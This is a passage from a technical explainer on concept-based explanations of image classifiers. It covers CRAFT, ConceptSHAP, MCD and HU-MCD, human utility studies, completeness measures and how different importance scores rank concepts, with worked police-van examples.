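where 5 is the squared length of the wheel vector (2, 0, 1). If a₁ rises by 0.1, the right side rises by 0.2, so *u* has to rise by 0.04 for the equation to remain true. This gives the rate of change, 0.4, without repeating or retracing the search. CRAFT does the same with a much larger set of equations, which includes the conditions that keep the scores from going negative. It can then draw a separate heatmap for each concept, using almost any existing heatmap method.

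In the paper's main illustration, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT highlights two concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and the ski pants people wear to clear snow. This explanation of the error is plausible because photographs of shovels often contain both, but it is unconfirmed.

### Do the explanations help people predict the network?

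Recognising a concept is useful only if it helps someone understand the network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed to test this by having people predict a network's answers. Participants study five images with the network's answer and an explanation for each, then predict its answers for seven new images without explanations. They do this three times. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who trained without explanations:

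utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The original study tested six kinds of heatmap in three scenarios, and Fel and colleagues later added ACE and CRAFT, with 22 to 32 people per method in each scenario.

The first scenario uses a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. Half of its answers are wrong, so knowing about dogs doesn't help people predict them. People who trained with CRAFT predicted the network's answers correctly 94% of the time on average, against 62% without explanations, for a utility of 1.53. The best heatmap method, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34, and ACE scored 1.15. A version of CRAFT that showed the class's concepts without heatmaps scored 1.38, so much of CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with heatmaps.

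In the second scenario, the network sorts leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart by shape. CRAFT scored 1.15, the two best heatmap methods both scored 1.13, and ACE scored 1.05. Fel and colleagues describe CRAFT's gains in both scenarios as significant but report no test statistics for them. The leaf result supports the claim that CRAFT is better than no explanation, but a lead of 0.02 over heatmaps, with about 30 people per group, is too small to count as an advantage. CRAFT's participants were also recruited later than the heatmap and no-explanation groups, whose results Fel and colleagues reused from 2021.

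No method helped in the third scenario, where a ResNet50 often confuses kit foxes with red foxes and half of its answers in the test are wrong. CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78. People who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, roughly chance, compared with 60% for those who had seen none.

This failure doesn't fit Colin and colleagues' explanation of why heatmaps failed on the same foxes. They suggested that when two classes look alike in the places that matter, people need to know what the network sees there as well as where it looks. CRAFT was designed to show what the network sees, but people still couldn't predict the network's answers. CRAFT's concepts may be too coarse to capture the difference between two kinds of fox, or the network's errors on these images may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. The huskies and wolves are an easier case because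 a single visible rule accounts for the network's behaviour.

### Five measures without people

Human studies are slow, so Fel and colleagues also compared the three factorisations by computation in *A Holistic Approach*. They used the next-to-last layer of three networks (EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) and ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so these were presumably crops. The results for ResNet50 were:

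| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Difference between subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference in distribution (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Reconstruction error is the size of the difference between *A* and *U Vᵀ* relative to the size of *A*. In the example with wheels and asphalt, it is 0.30 for k-means and 0 for the other two. The ResNet50 errors follow the order the constraints imply, and they are all large, with even PCA's more than 0.5.

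Sparsity is the share of concept scores that are zero. The paper's text defines it as the share that are not zero, but the numbers only make sense with the opposite definition. K-means uses one concept per image, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies a dictionary of 20 concepts. With NMF, 44% of the scores are zero, so about 11 of the 20 concepts are active in a typical image, which is fewer than the 20 with PCA but still a lot for a person to take in.

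To measure stability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar concept vectors from different runs, and compared their directions. PCA's vectors changed the most. Instability is a serious problem for an explanation because two analysts with different photographs of the same class could find different concepts.

The last two measures assess whether the rebuilt activations are plausible. One compares the distributions of original and rebuilt activations by how far the points in one would have to move to match the other. The other measures how far each rebuilt activation lies from the nearest real ones. K-means does well on this measure because a cluster's centre usually has real activations around it. PCA can produce negative values, which never occur after a ReLU, and the network's response to such an input may be a poor guide to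 its normal behaviour.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. Their figures show more clearly that it is a compromise than that it is the best one. NMF is never alone in last place on any measure for any of the three networks, but on ResNet50 it doesn't rank first outright on any measure. An analyst who cared most about stability could reasonably choose k-means. The argument for NMF is stronger if we also consider its lower reconstruction error and the human study by Zhang and colleagues, in which its concepts were at least as recognisable as those of k-means.

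The last layers of ResNet50 scored better than earlier ones on the same five measures. This is compatible with CRAFT's recursion, which goes back to earlier layers because the late ones blend concepts. A blended concept can still be stable and easy to rebuild, and none of the five measures would detect the blending.

### Negative activations and separate classes

NMF works only on tables without negative numbers. Networks with ReLU layers produce non-negative activations, but vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, generally produce activations of both signs. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) therefore uses NMF for ResNets and a variant called Semi-NMF for transformers. Semi-NMF keeps the concept scores non-negative but allows negative numbers in the concept vectors. This means that concepts can again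 cancel each other, so an activation is no longer a simple list of parts. For example, if the concept vectors are (2, −1) and (0, 1), a patch that scores 1 for both has the activation (2, 0), because the 1 in the second vector cancels the −1 in the first.

ICE and CRAFT also build a separate dictionary for every class. The survey *FICNN* (2023) notes that ACE and ICE have to run on the images of one class at a time. For ImageNet, 25 concepts per class would give 25,000 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space. The methods don't link similar concepts across classes, so an analyst who wants to know whether huskies and wolves share a snow concept has to match the vectors afterwards. Classes with few photographs may not provide enough data for a useful dictionary.

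The analyst also has to choose the number of concepts. With NMF, going from 10 to 11 concepts may change all the existing ones, whereas PCA only adds one vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the number by how well the reconstructions preserve the network's predictions. In their tests, PCA preserved predictions best, with NMF close behind and k-means last.

Ordinary NMF doesn't use those predictions when it builds the dictionary. It minimises the error in the activations, but a small error in a direction that the class weights depend on can change the prediction, while a large error elsewhere may not. *FACE* (2025) adds a penalty to the quantity that NMF minimises, for differences between the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations and from the rebuilt ones. This targets the right problem, but it also fits the dictionary to the quantity used to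 judge it, so the comparison has to use images that weren't used in the fitting.

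## Whether the concepts found are enough: ConceptSHAP and concept subspaces

A list of concepts can be readable and well ranked but still leave out most of what a network relies on. In ICE's formula for a class logit, whatever the concepts miss goes into the remainder, which may be large. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced completeness, a measure of how much a list covers, and a way of learning concepts that score well on it. The method is known as ConceptSHAP, after its ranking step, which uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts.

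### Accuracy from concept scores alone

To measure completeness, one throws away the activations, keeps only the concept scores, and checks how accurately they still predict the class:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten equally common classes, so that guessing is right 10% of the time. If the network is 90% accurate and predictions made from the concept scores alone are 70% accurate, completeness is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. Concepts that predict no better than guessing have a completeness of 0.

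Yeh and colleagues predict a class from the concept scores by cutting the network in two at a chosen layer. The first half produces an activation for each patch, and its dot product with each concept vector gives the concept scores. They set scores below a threshold to zero, since a low score only means that the concept is absent, and rescale each patch's vector of scores to a common length. A small network with 500 hidden units then learns to convert the scores back into activations, which the unchanged second half classifies. The definition requires the best possible conversion, but in practice they can only use the best one that training finds.

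Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, not the network's predictions. If the network and the concept-based version are each right on 90% of the images, completeness is 1, even though they may disagree on up to 20% of the images if their errors fall on different ones.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't always be divided among them. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when a picture contains a circle or a cross but not both, and each shape appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Someone who knows only whether there is a circle will predict the output correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of the cross. Each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. Anyone who tested concepts one at a time would discard both. The TCAV score may miss such concepts too, because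 it only measures how the output responds to a small step along one vector.

### Learning a complete set

ConceptSHAP learns its concept vectors and the conversion network together, while the original network stays fixed. Training maximises the sum

log P(correct label) + λ₁ × (closeness of each concept to its top patches) − λ₂ × (similarity between concepts)

The first term is the log of the probability that the rebuilt activations give to the correct label, so it rewards completeness. The second is the average dot product between each concept vector and the patches nearest to it, so it favours concepts whose top examples resemble one another. The third penalises concept vectors that point in similar directions. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

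Unlike ICE and CRAFT, the method learns one dictionary for all classes. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts from an Inception-V3 network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They then had to delete 17 near-duplicates, so the penalty on similar vectors only partly worked. Among the remaining 53, a grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large dark eyes for squirrels, rabbits and weasels. The concepts were more complete than those from ACE, PCA and k-means, which is unsurprising because only ConceptSHAP trained for completeness. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers removed the completeness term from training.

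### Shapes with a known answer

With photographs of animals, nobody knows which concepts a method ought to find. Yeh and colleagues therefore made images from 15 shapes in random colours and positions, with each shape appearing in about half of the images. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five shapes. For example, one label was "yes" if the image contained shape 3, and another was "yes" if it contained shape 2 or shape 3 but not both. A good method should return only the five relevant shapes.

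Each method produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten closest image patches for each concept and named the shape that the patches had in common, with eight students assessing each method. On average, they identified this many of the five relevant shapes:

| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) |
| --- | --- |
| ConceptSHAP | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 |
| K-means | 3.8 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 |
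| ACE, with its own segments | 2.75 |

The other methods returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked up irrelevant shapes. All eight students found all five shapes with ConceptSHAP, which is good evidence that the method can recover the right concepts under these conditions, but the conditions favored it. ConceptSHAP learns from the labels, which here depended on exactly the shapes it had to find, while PCA and k-means don't use the labels. The researchers also asked for five concepts, the correct number, which an analyst of a real network wouldn't know. Grobrügge and colleagues note that no rigorous study of this kind had compared ConceptSHAP with similar methods on real photographs.

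### What the conversion network can hide

A high completeness score may be largely due to the conversion network. Suppose a method finds only two concepts, wheel and window, for a network that distinguishes cabs, buses and trams. All three vehicles have both. But the wheel vector may also respond weakly to yellow paint, so the ratio of wheel score to window score is slightly higher for cabs. A conversion network with 500 hidden units can learn to classify every vehicle correctly from such ratios. Completeness would then be 1, even though yellow paint, the feature that identifies a cab, isn't one of the two concepts.

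The conversion network has many inputs because it receives the scores for each patch separately. On a 7-by-7 grid, 53 concepts give 2,597 scores per photograph. Yeh and colleagues keep the second half of the original network partly so that the score reflects the model they are explaining. This is a weak restriction, since the conversion network may produce activations that no photograph would. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* makes the related criticism that ConceptSHAP and similar methods measure importance on an approximation of the network instead of the network itself.

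Despite this objection, a low completeness score is good evidence that the list is missing something if the conversion network was trained well, because that network can't recover information that the concept scores have lost. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the information is present in the concept scores, but the original network may use it differently, or people may be unable to see it in the concept's examples. For example, a list of every neuron in a layer would explain nothing, yet it would be perfectly complete because it loses no information.

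How much a learned conversion helps in practice has to be measured. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares two errors on a ResNet-50, using dictionaries of 5, 25 and 50 concepts from five methods, including PCA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder. The first is the error in the network's output when a method's own decoder rebuilds the activations, as *U Vᵀ* does in ICE. The second is the smallest error that any function of the concept scores could achieve, which measures how much information the scores retain.

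Training new functions on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%. For these dictionaries, near the end of this network, a learned conversion was therefore little better than the ordinary decoder. This makes the objection less worrying, but doesn't settle it for ConceptSHAP, which trains its concepts and conversion network together and was not among the five methods. The smallest possible error also can't be computed exactly, and there might be a better function than the ones Kůr and colleagues tried.

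### Concepts with several directions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* avoids the conversion network. It also defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all the activations that can be built from a small set of directions. In ICE and CRAFT, a concept is a single direction, so a patch can contain more or less of it but can't contain a different version of it. In MCD, a wheel concept could have one direction that varies with the tyre and another that varies with the hubcap, and both would count as wheel.

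The method finds these subspaces in four steps:

1. It collects the activations at individual grid positions from many images, which can come from one class or from all of them.
2. It looks for a way to rebuild each activation from as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same subspace can usually rebuild one another, so the method links them and groups those with strong links. This technique is called sparse subspace clustering. Unlike k-means, it doesn't depend on how close together the activations are.
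3. It applies PCA to each group and keeps the main directions, with a rule of thumb to decide how many. These directions span the concept.
4. It puts everything at right angles to all the concepts into one further subspace, the residual.

Any new activation then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the residual, provided the subspaces don't overlap, which held in all the paper's experiments. At the last layer, where only averaging and a weighted sum remain, the class logit splits in the same way.

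Take a layer with four neurons, and suppose for simplicity that the wheel concept covers the first two, the livery concept covers the third, and the residual is the fourth. Real subspaces rarely line up with neurons like this. A photograph has the activation (2, 1, 3, 4), the weights for police van are (1, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the constant is 0.5. The contributions are:

- wheel: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5
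- livery: 3 × 1 = 3
- residual: 4 × (−0.5) = −2

With the constant, they add up to 4, which is exactly the network's logit.

### Why the sum always works out

This exactness comes from the residual, so almost any choice of concepts would give it, even subspaces chosen at random. If the method had missed livery, the third neuron would have gone into the residual, which would then contribute 3 − 2 = 1, and the total would still be 2.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4. Kůr and colleagues show that MCD's sum is a special case of a general rule that any method that rebuilds the activations exactly also recovers the output exactly. They add that a separate evaluation is needed to determine whether the concepts mean anything.

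The residual is also hard to interpret because its parts may have nothing in common except that the concepts don't capture them. It may contain background, rare objects and patterns that no person would recognise, and these may push the logit in opposite directions and cancel out. A net effect of zero on the logit for one photograph therefore does not prove that the rest of the activation is irrelevant.

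A more informative number is the share of the class weights that the concepts cover. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* uses this as its own completeness score:

η = 1 − |w_residual|² / |w|²

Here *w* is the list of class weights and w_residual is the part in the residual. In the example, the squared length of the weights is 1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.5. The residual accounts for 0.25 of this, so η is 0.9. Without the livery concept, η falls to 0.5. Unlike the exact sum, this score drops when a concept is missing, and it needs no trained conversion.

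However, η depends only on the weights, not on the photographs. In the example, the concepts cover 90% of the squared weights, but this photograph activates the fourth neuron so strongly that the residual subtracts 2 from the logit, while the concepts add 5.5. The score also isn't comparable with Yeh and colleagues' completeness, because the two scales have no fixed relation.

Kůr and colleagues give a limit that takes the activations into account. Leaving out the residual changes a logit by at most the length of the weights times the length of the residual. In the example, this limit is 1.58 × 4 ≈ 6.3, while the actual change is 2. In their ResNet-50 tests, the typical error over all class logits was about a quarter of the corresponding limit at the last layer. The errors were spread over many directions, and the class scores responded weakly to most of them. A small reconstruction error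 therefore guarantees a small error in the logits, but a large one may also change them little.

### Five concepts or two hundred directions

The main experiments in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* use ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 retrained with an improved recipe. On average, MCD needed 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5, while a PCA-based version of ICE needed 146.7. The paper presents this as a gain in conciseness, since 147 concepts are too many for a person to look through.

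MCD's advantage is smaller than it appears, because each of its concepts had 44.2 directions on average. The 4.8 concepts it needed therefore use roughly 210 directions, more than PCA used for the same score. Grouping directions into fewer concepts helps a reader only if each concept looks like one thing. The researchers acknowledge that a single enormous concept could reach any score. When they replaced subspace clustering with k-means, 2.7 concepts were enough, but these were so broad that they were hard to tell apart. The comparison with ICE also used PCA, although Zhang and colleagues had already found PCA's concepts harder to recognise than NMF's.

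An η of 0.5 leaves half of the squared weights unexplained, along with more than 1,800 of the layer's 2,048 directions. For one photograph of a police van, the first concept looked like windows and livery, the second like livery again, and the others like blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two made up most of the logit. The residual, which covered mainly the background, was the only part that lowered the class's logit.

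The share that a few concepts can cover also varies a lot between networks. For the class beach wagon, five concepts reached 0.89 on the original ResNet50 and 0.84 on a Swin transformer, but only 0.49 on the retrained ResNet50. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less on the retrained network than three did on the original. The retrained network was more accurate than the original (84% against 80%), so better performance may come with a representation that is harder to summarise, though one pair of networks is weak evidence.

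### HU-MCD: segments that people can recognise

MCD was designed to be faithful to the network, and nothing in it favours concepts that people would recognise. HU-MCD keeps the subspaces, the residual and the exact sum, but finds concepts in image segments instead of grid positions. Grobrügge and colleagues took 400 training photographs per class, segmented them with the Segment Anything Model, and applied subspace clustering to the activations of the masked segments. They set the number of concepts for a class to the average number of segments per image, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it.

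The original masking technique fills a border around the visible area with the average colour of neighbouring pixels, which would erase the shape of a small part such as a tyre. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer, although this exposes a narrow band around each segment. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, it first shrinks the visible area, because a large piece of background could otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

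In the study with 41 participants, HU-MCD did best on every measure. When participants matched regions to concepts, its lead over MCD was even larger than its lead over ACE:

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
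| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. The last two rows, which compare the words participants used, suggest why. For MCD, descriptions of two different concepts were almost as similar as two people's descriptions of the same concept. MCD's concepts seem to be near-duplicates, like ACE's ocean surfaces, which is a serious weakness for a method whose main appeal is a short list. The study may be a little hard on MCD, because the researchers made it produce at least five concepts per class, and they excluded participants who scored below 20%. Neither seems likely to explain the 39-point gap.

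Grobrügge and colleagues checked the ranking by masking concepts in 500 photographs, starting with the most important. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, since a method with bigger segments would otherwise have an advantage. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with MCD or ACE. In the reverse test, which reveals concepts, HU-MCD did better than MCD or about as well. They report both results as curves and give no single figure for the size of the lead.

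A steep fall doesn't always mean that the concepts are informative. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* points out that the steepest possible fall comes from putting the whole object into one concept, which gives a reader no more information than a heatmap. HU-MCD's concepts include whole objects as well as parts, which could explain some of its lead. The deletion test also skips segments that belong mainly to the residual, on the assumption that they don't matter much, so it tests the order of the listed concepts but not how much the list omits.

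Using segments also weakens the exact sum. The sum holds for any activation that is split, but HU-MCD splits the activations of masked segments, so the contributions for a tyre add up to the logit the network gives the tyre on its own. The logits of a van's separate pieces need not combine into the logit of the intact van, because earlier layers respond to several pieces at once. Splitting the activation of the whole photograph still gives an exact sum, but it doesn't assign a contribution to each segment.

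HU-MCD found one concept that an analyst would want to know about, which was human hands for the class tailed frog. The hands presumably appear because people often hold the frogs in photographs. HU-MCD's importance score gives the hands a definite share of the class weights, which ACE can't do. Neither the share nor the exact sum shows whether the network would still recognise a frog without the hand.

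## Ranking concepts by importance: one set of concepts, several scores

ACE ranks its concepts by TCAV score, and CRAFT ranks them by Sobol indices. These measures can put the same concepts in different orders for the same network and photographs, so calling one concept the most important means little without naming the measure. A dictionary needs a ranking because it contains whatever helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not it affects the network's answer. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on grass, where the network may represent the grass without needing it to recognise the dog.

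### Six scores for one police van

Suppose a network's score for the class "police van" depends on three concept scores: u₁ for the lettering "Police", u₂ for the police logo and u₃ for the tyres.

g(u) = max(u₁, u₂) + 0.2·u₃

The network uses the lettering or the logo, whichever scores higher, and the tyres add a little. One photograph has the concept scores u = (1, 0.9, 1) for lettering, logo and tyres, so its class score is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The baseline, which represents an absent concept, is 0 for all three.

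TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative ∂g/∂u_i, the rate at which the class score rises with the score of concept *i*. The derivative is 1 for the lettering, 0 for the logo and 0.2 for the tyres. The logo's derivative is 0 because a slightly stronger logo would still be weaker than the lettering. TCAV therefore counts this photograph as positive for both the lettering and the tyres, with equal weight.

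Gradient times input keeps the size of the derivative and multiplies it by how much of the concept is present:

G_i = u_i × ∂g/∂u_i

This gives 1, 0 and 0.2. A concept that is absent from the photograph gets 0, however strongly the network would respond to it.

Integrated gradients replaces the derivative at one point with its average along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph's concept scores:

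IG_i = u_i × (average of ∂g/∂u_i on the line from 0 to u)

The lettering stays ahead of the logo all along this line, so the result is again 1, 0 and 0.2. The two measures differ when an effect levels off. Suppose a class score rises one for one with a concept score until the concept score reaches 1, then stays flat. For a photograph with a concept score of 2, the derivative is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the amount the concept adds to the class score, because the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second.

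Occlusion needs no derivatives. It removes one concept and measures how far the class score falls:

O_i = g(u) − g(u with u_i set to 0)

Without the lettering, the logo contributes in its place, so the class score falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. The three values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. A concept's value is the amount by which it raises the class score when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

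φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ g(S and i) − g(S) ]

*S* runs over every set of concepts that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of concepts in the set, *k* is the total number of concepts, and g(S) is the class score with only the concepts in *S* present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*. The lettering adds 1 in the three of six orders where it comes before the logo and 0.1 in the other three, so its value is 0.55. The logo adds 0.9 when it comes before the lettering and nothing when it comes after, which averages 0.45. The tyres always add 0.2.

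ConceptSHAP divides completeness, rather than the class score, in this way. In the earlier example of a network that outputs "yes" for a circle or a cross but not both, each shape gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although neither has any completeness on its own.

The total Sobol index measures variation. Suppose a coin toss decides for each concept whether it keeps its score or drops to 0. The class score, now called *Y*, varies from toss to toss. The index for a concept is the variance that remains, on average, when one fixes all the other tosses, as a share of the total variance:

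S_i = E[ Var(Y | the other tosses) ] / Var(Y)

With the logo absent, the lettering changes the class score by 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. With the logo present, it changes the score by only 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.0025. Dividing the average of these two variances, 0.1263, by the total variance, 0.1869, gives the lettering an index of about 0.68. The three indices add up to more than 1 because variation that depends on the lettering and the logo together counts towards both of their indices.

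| Measure | Lettering | Logo | Tyres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the derivative (TCAV) | positive | zero | positive |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

### Concepts that can stand in for each other

The ranking changes with the scoring method because the lettering and the logo can replace each other. Occlusion removes one while the other is still there, so it ranks the tyres first. Gradient times input gives all the credit to the lettering, which is the stronger of the two in this photograph. Shapley values and Sobol indices also include cases where the lettering is missing, so the logo gets credit as a substitute.

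All of these results are correct. For someone who wants to know the effect of removing only the lettering, 0.1 is the right answer. But occlusion can badly mislead someone looking for everything a network relies on. If the lettering and the logo both had a concept score of 1, occlusion would give each of them 0, although removing both would cut the class score from 1.2 to 0.2. An analyst could overlook a watermark in the same way if the network can fall back on the object itself.

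Another weakness of gradient times input is that a small change in a concept score can change its values sharply. If the logo's concept score rose from 0.9 to 1.1, the values would jump from (1, 0, 0.2) to (0, 1.1, 0.2), while the Shapley values would move only to (0.5, 0.6, 0.2). But calculating Shapley values exactly requires the class score for every set of concepts, which for 25 concepts means more than 33 million sets, so in practice they have to be estimated from a sample.

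### From one image to a class

Apart from the TCAV score, these measures apply to one photograph at a time. Ranking concepts for a whole class requires combining their scores across many photographs, and how they are combined can also change the order.

In a set of ten photographs of police vans, the concept scores for lettering, logo and tyres are (1, 0.9, 1) in six photographs and (0.9, 1, 1) in the other four. The TCAV scores are 0.6 for the lettering, 0.4 for the logo and 1.0 for the tyres, so the tyres rank first, but they rank last by the average of gradient times input, which is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the weight of the tyres in the class score were 0.002 instead of 0.2, their TCAV score would still be 1.0, because the derivative would still be positive in every photograph. TCAV's significance test would not reveal the smaller weight, since it tests whether scores differ reliably from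 0.5.

An average can hide a rare concept. Suppose a watermark adds 3 to the class score in one photograph out of a hundred and is absent from the rest. Its average contribution is 0.03, but its maximum is 3. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept-based explanations, uses the maximum over the images that the model assigns to the class. This would find the watermark, but a single odd image can then decide a concept's rank.

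### Heatmap methods applied to concepts

Most of these measures were first developed to draw heatmaps, which score pixels instead of concepts. Fel and colleagues showed how to apply them to concepts. They change the concept scores *u*, rebuild the activation as *u Vᵀ*, and pass it through the rest of the network. Any method that measures how the output responds to pixels can then measure how it responds to concepts.

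Seen this way, ACE and CRAFT had used only two of the available methods: TCAV's derivative, which corresponds to the saliency map, and Sobol indices, which already had a heatmap version. The researchers adapted seven more, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. RISE hides concepts at random and averages the class score over the cases that keep a given concept. If a coin toss decides whether to hide each concept, RISE gives 1.1, 1.05 and 0.925 for the police van, the same order as the Shapley values.

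To compare the rankings, they also transferred three tests from the literature on heatmaps:

- C-Deletion sets the concept scores to 0 one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. A good ranking makes it fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
- C-Insertion starts with every concept at 0 and restores the most important ones first. Here a larger area is better.
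- C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts of a fixed size. It measures the correlation between the total importance of each set and the fall in the class score.

For the police van, the first two tests give these curves:

| Ranking | Class score during deletion | Class score during insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lettering, tyres, logo (gradient times input) | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 1.2, 1.2 |
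| Lettering, logo, tyres (Shapley, Sobol, RISE) | 1.2, 1.1, 0.2, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1.2 |
| Tyres, lettering, logo (occlusion) | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

The Shapley order is best for deletion because it removes both substitutes early. Gradient times input gives the best order for insertion, since the logo adds nothing once the lettering is there. No order of these three concepts is best on both tests. C-μFidelity can also depend on the size of the sets removed. Occlusion scores correlate perfectly with the effect of removing single concepts, because they are defined as that effect, but their correlation with the effect of removing pairs is −0.8.

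Fel and colleagues ran eight methods on four blocks of a ResNet50, and averaged the deletion and insertion curves over ten ImageNet classes. On average, the rankings did better on all three tests in later blocks. This result assumes that deletion is a fair test. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) dispute that in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, partly because setting a concept score to 0 may not remove the concept cleanly.

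### Why four methods are optimal at the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues proved that at the penultimate layer, where the logit is just a weighted sum of the activation's values, no ranking can do better on any of the three tests than gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion or RISE. The proof depends on the logit being a sum with a separate term for each concept, as in ICE's formula. The first concept's term is u₁(v₁ · w), where *w* is the class weights.

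The derivative with respect to u₁ is v₁ · w everywhere, so gradient times input is u₁(v₁ · w). Integrated gradients gives the same value because it averages a constant derivative. Occlusion also gives this value because removing the concept removes only the term u₁(v₁ · w). RISE gives half of this value plus a constant shared by all concepts, so it ranks them in the same order.

Since the terms don't affect one another, deleting the three largest lowers the logit more than deleting any other three. The same holds for any number of concepts, so deleting the largest terms first is optimal at every step. Likewise, inserting the largest terms first raises the logit the most. For C-μFidelity, the fall in the logit equals the sum of the deleted terms, so the correlation is exactly 1. Shapley values also equal the terms here, so they would be optimal too, though the paper did not include them.

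Other measures fall short even at this layer:

- The derivative alone is v₁ · w, so a concept can rank high in a photograph that doesn't contain it.
- The TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 when the output is the logit, because the derivative has the same sign for every image. It sorts the concepts into two groups but does not rank them within either.
- A total Sobol index is the square of the concept's term divided by the sum of all the squares. If three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1, their indices are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The concept that lowers the logit comes second, and deleting it early raises the logit again.

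If no concept lowers the logit, Sobol indices also give the optimal order.

The theorem is correct but modest. The four methods and the three tests all describe the effect of setting terms of the same sum to 0, so their agreement is unsurprising. The theorem does not cover the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and it applies to the logit, not to the class probability, which also depends on the other classes. Its main practical use is in choosing a measure at this layer, since an analyst can pick whichever of the four needs the least computation and do equally well on these tests.

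At earlier layers the class score is generally no longer a sum of separate terms. A single neuron with a ReLU is enough to produce the behaviour of the police van, because

max(u₁, u₂) = u₂ + ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

The effect of one concept now depends on the other, so the proof no longer applies. For the police van, gradient times input and integrated gradients are best on insertion but not on deletion, and occlusion is best on neither. These three methods may still work well on a real network's earlier layers, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Fel and colleagues state this restriction and use integrated gradients on the penultimate layer for the rest of their paper.

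### Sobol indices against TCAV

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues argue for Sobol indices on the grounds that derivatives in large networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. The argument therefore applies mainly to earlier layers. Sobol indices are computed from larger changes to the concepts, without derivatives. CRAFT multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1 instead of switching it on or off. For the police van, this gives indices of about 0.67, 0.44 and 0.06, so the order stays the same.

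They compared the two rankings on more than 100,000 images by deleting and inserting concepts and recording the change in the logit. The logit fell faster during deletion and rose faster during insertion when concepts were ranked by Sobol indices. They report that the result also held when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisations.

This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores do, at least by these tests. It is weaker evidence for Sobol indices in general, because TCAV discards the size of every effect. Part of the gain may come from accounting for size, which gradient times input also does with much less computation. The comparison cannot separate this gain from the benefit of avoiding noisy derivatives.

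### Rankings since 2025

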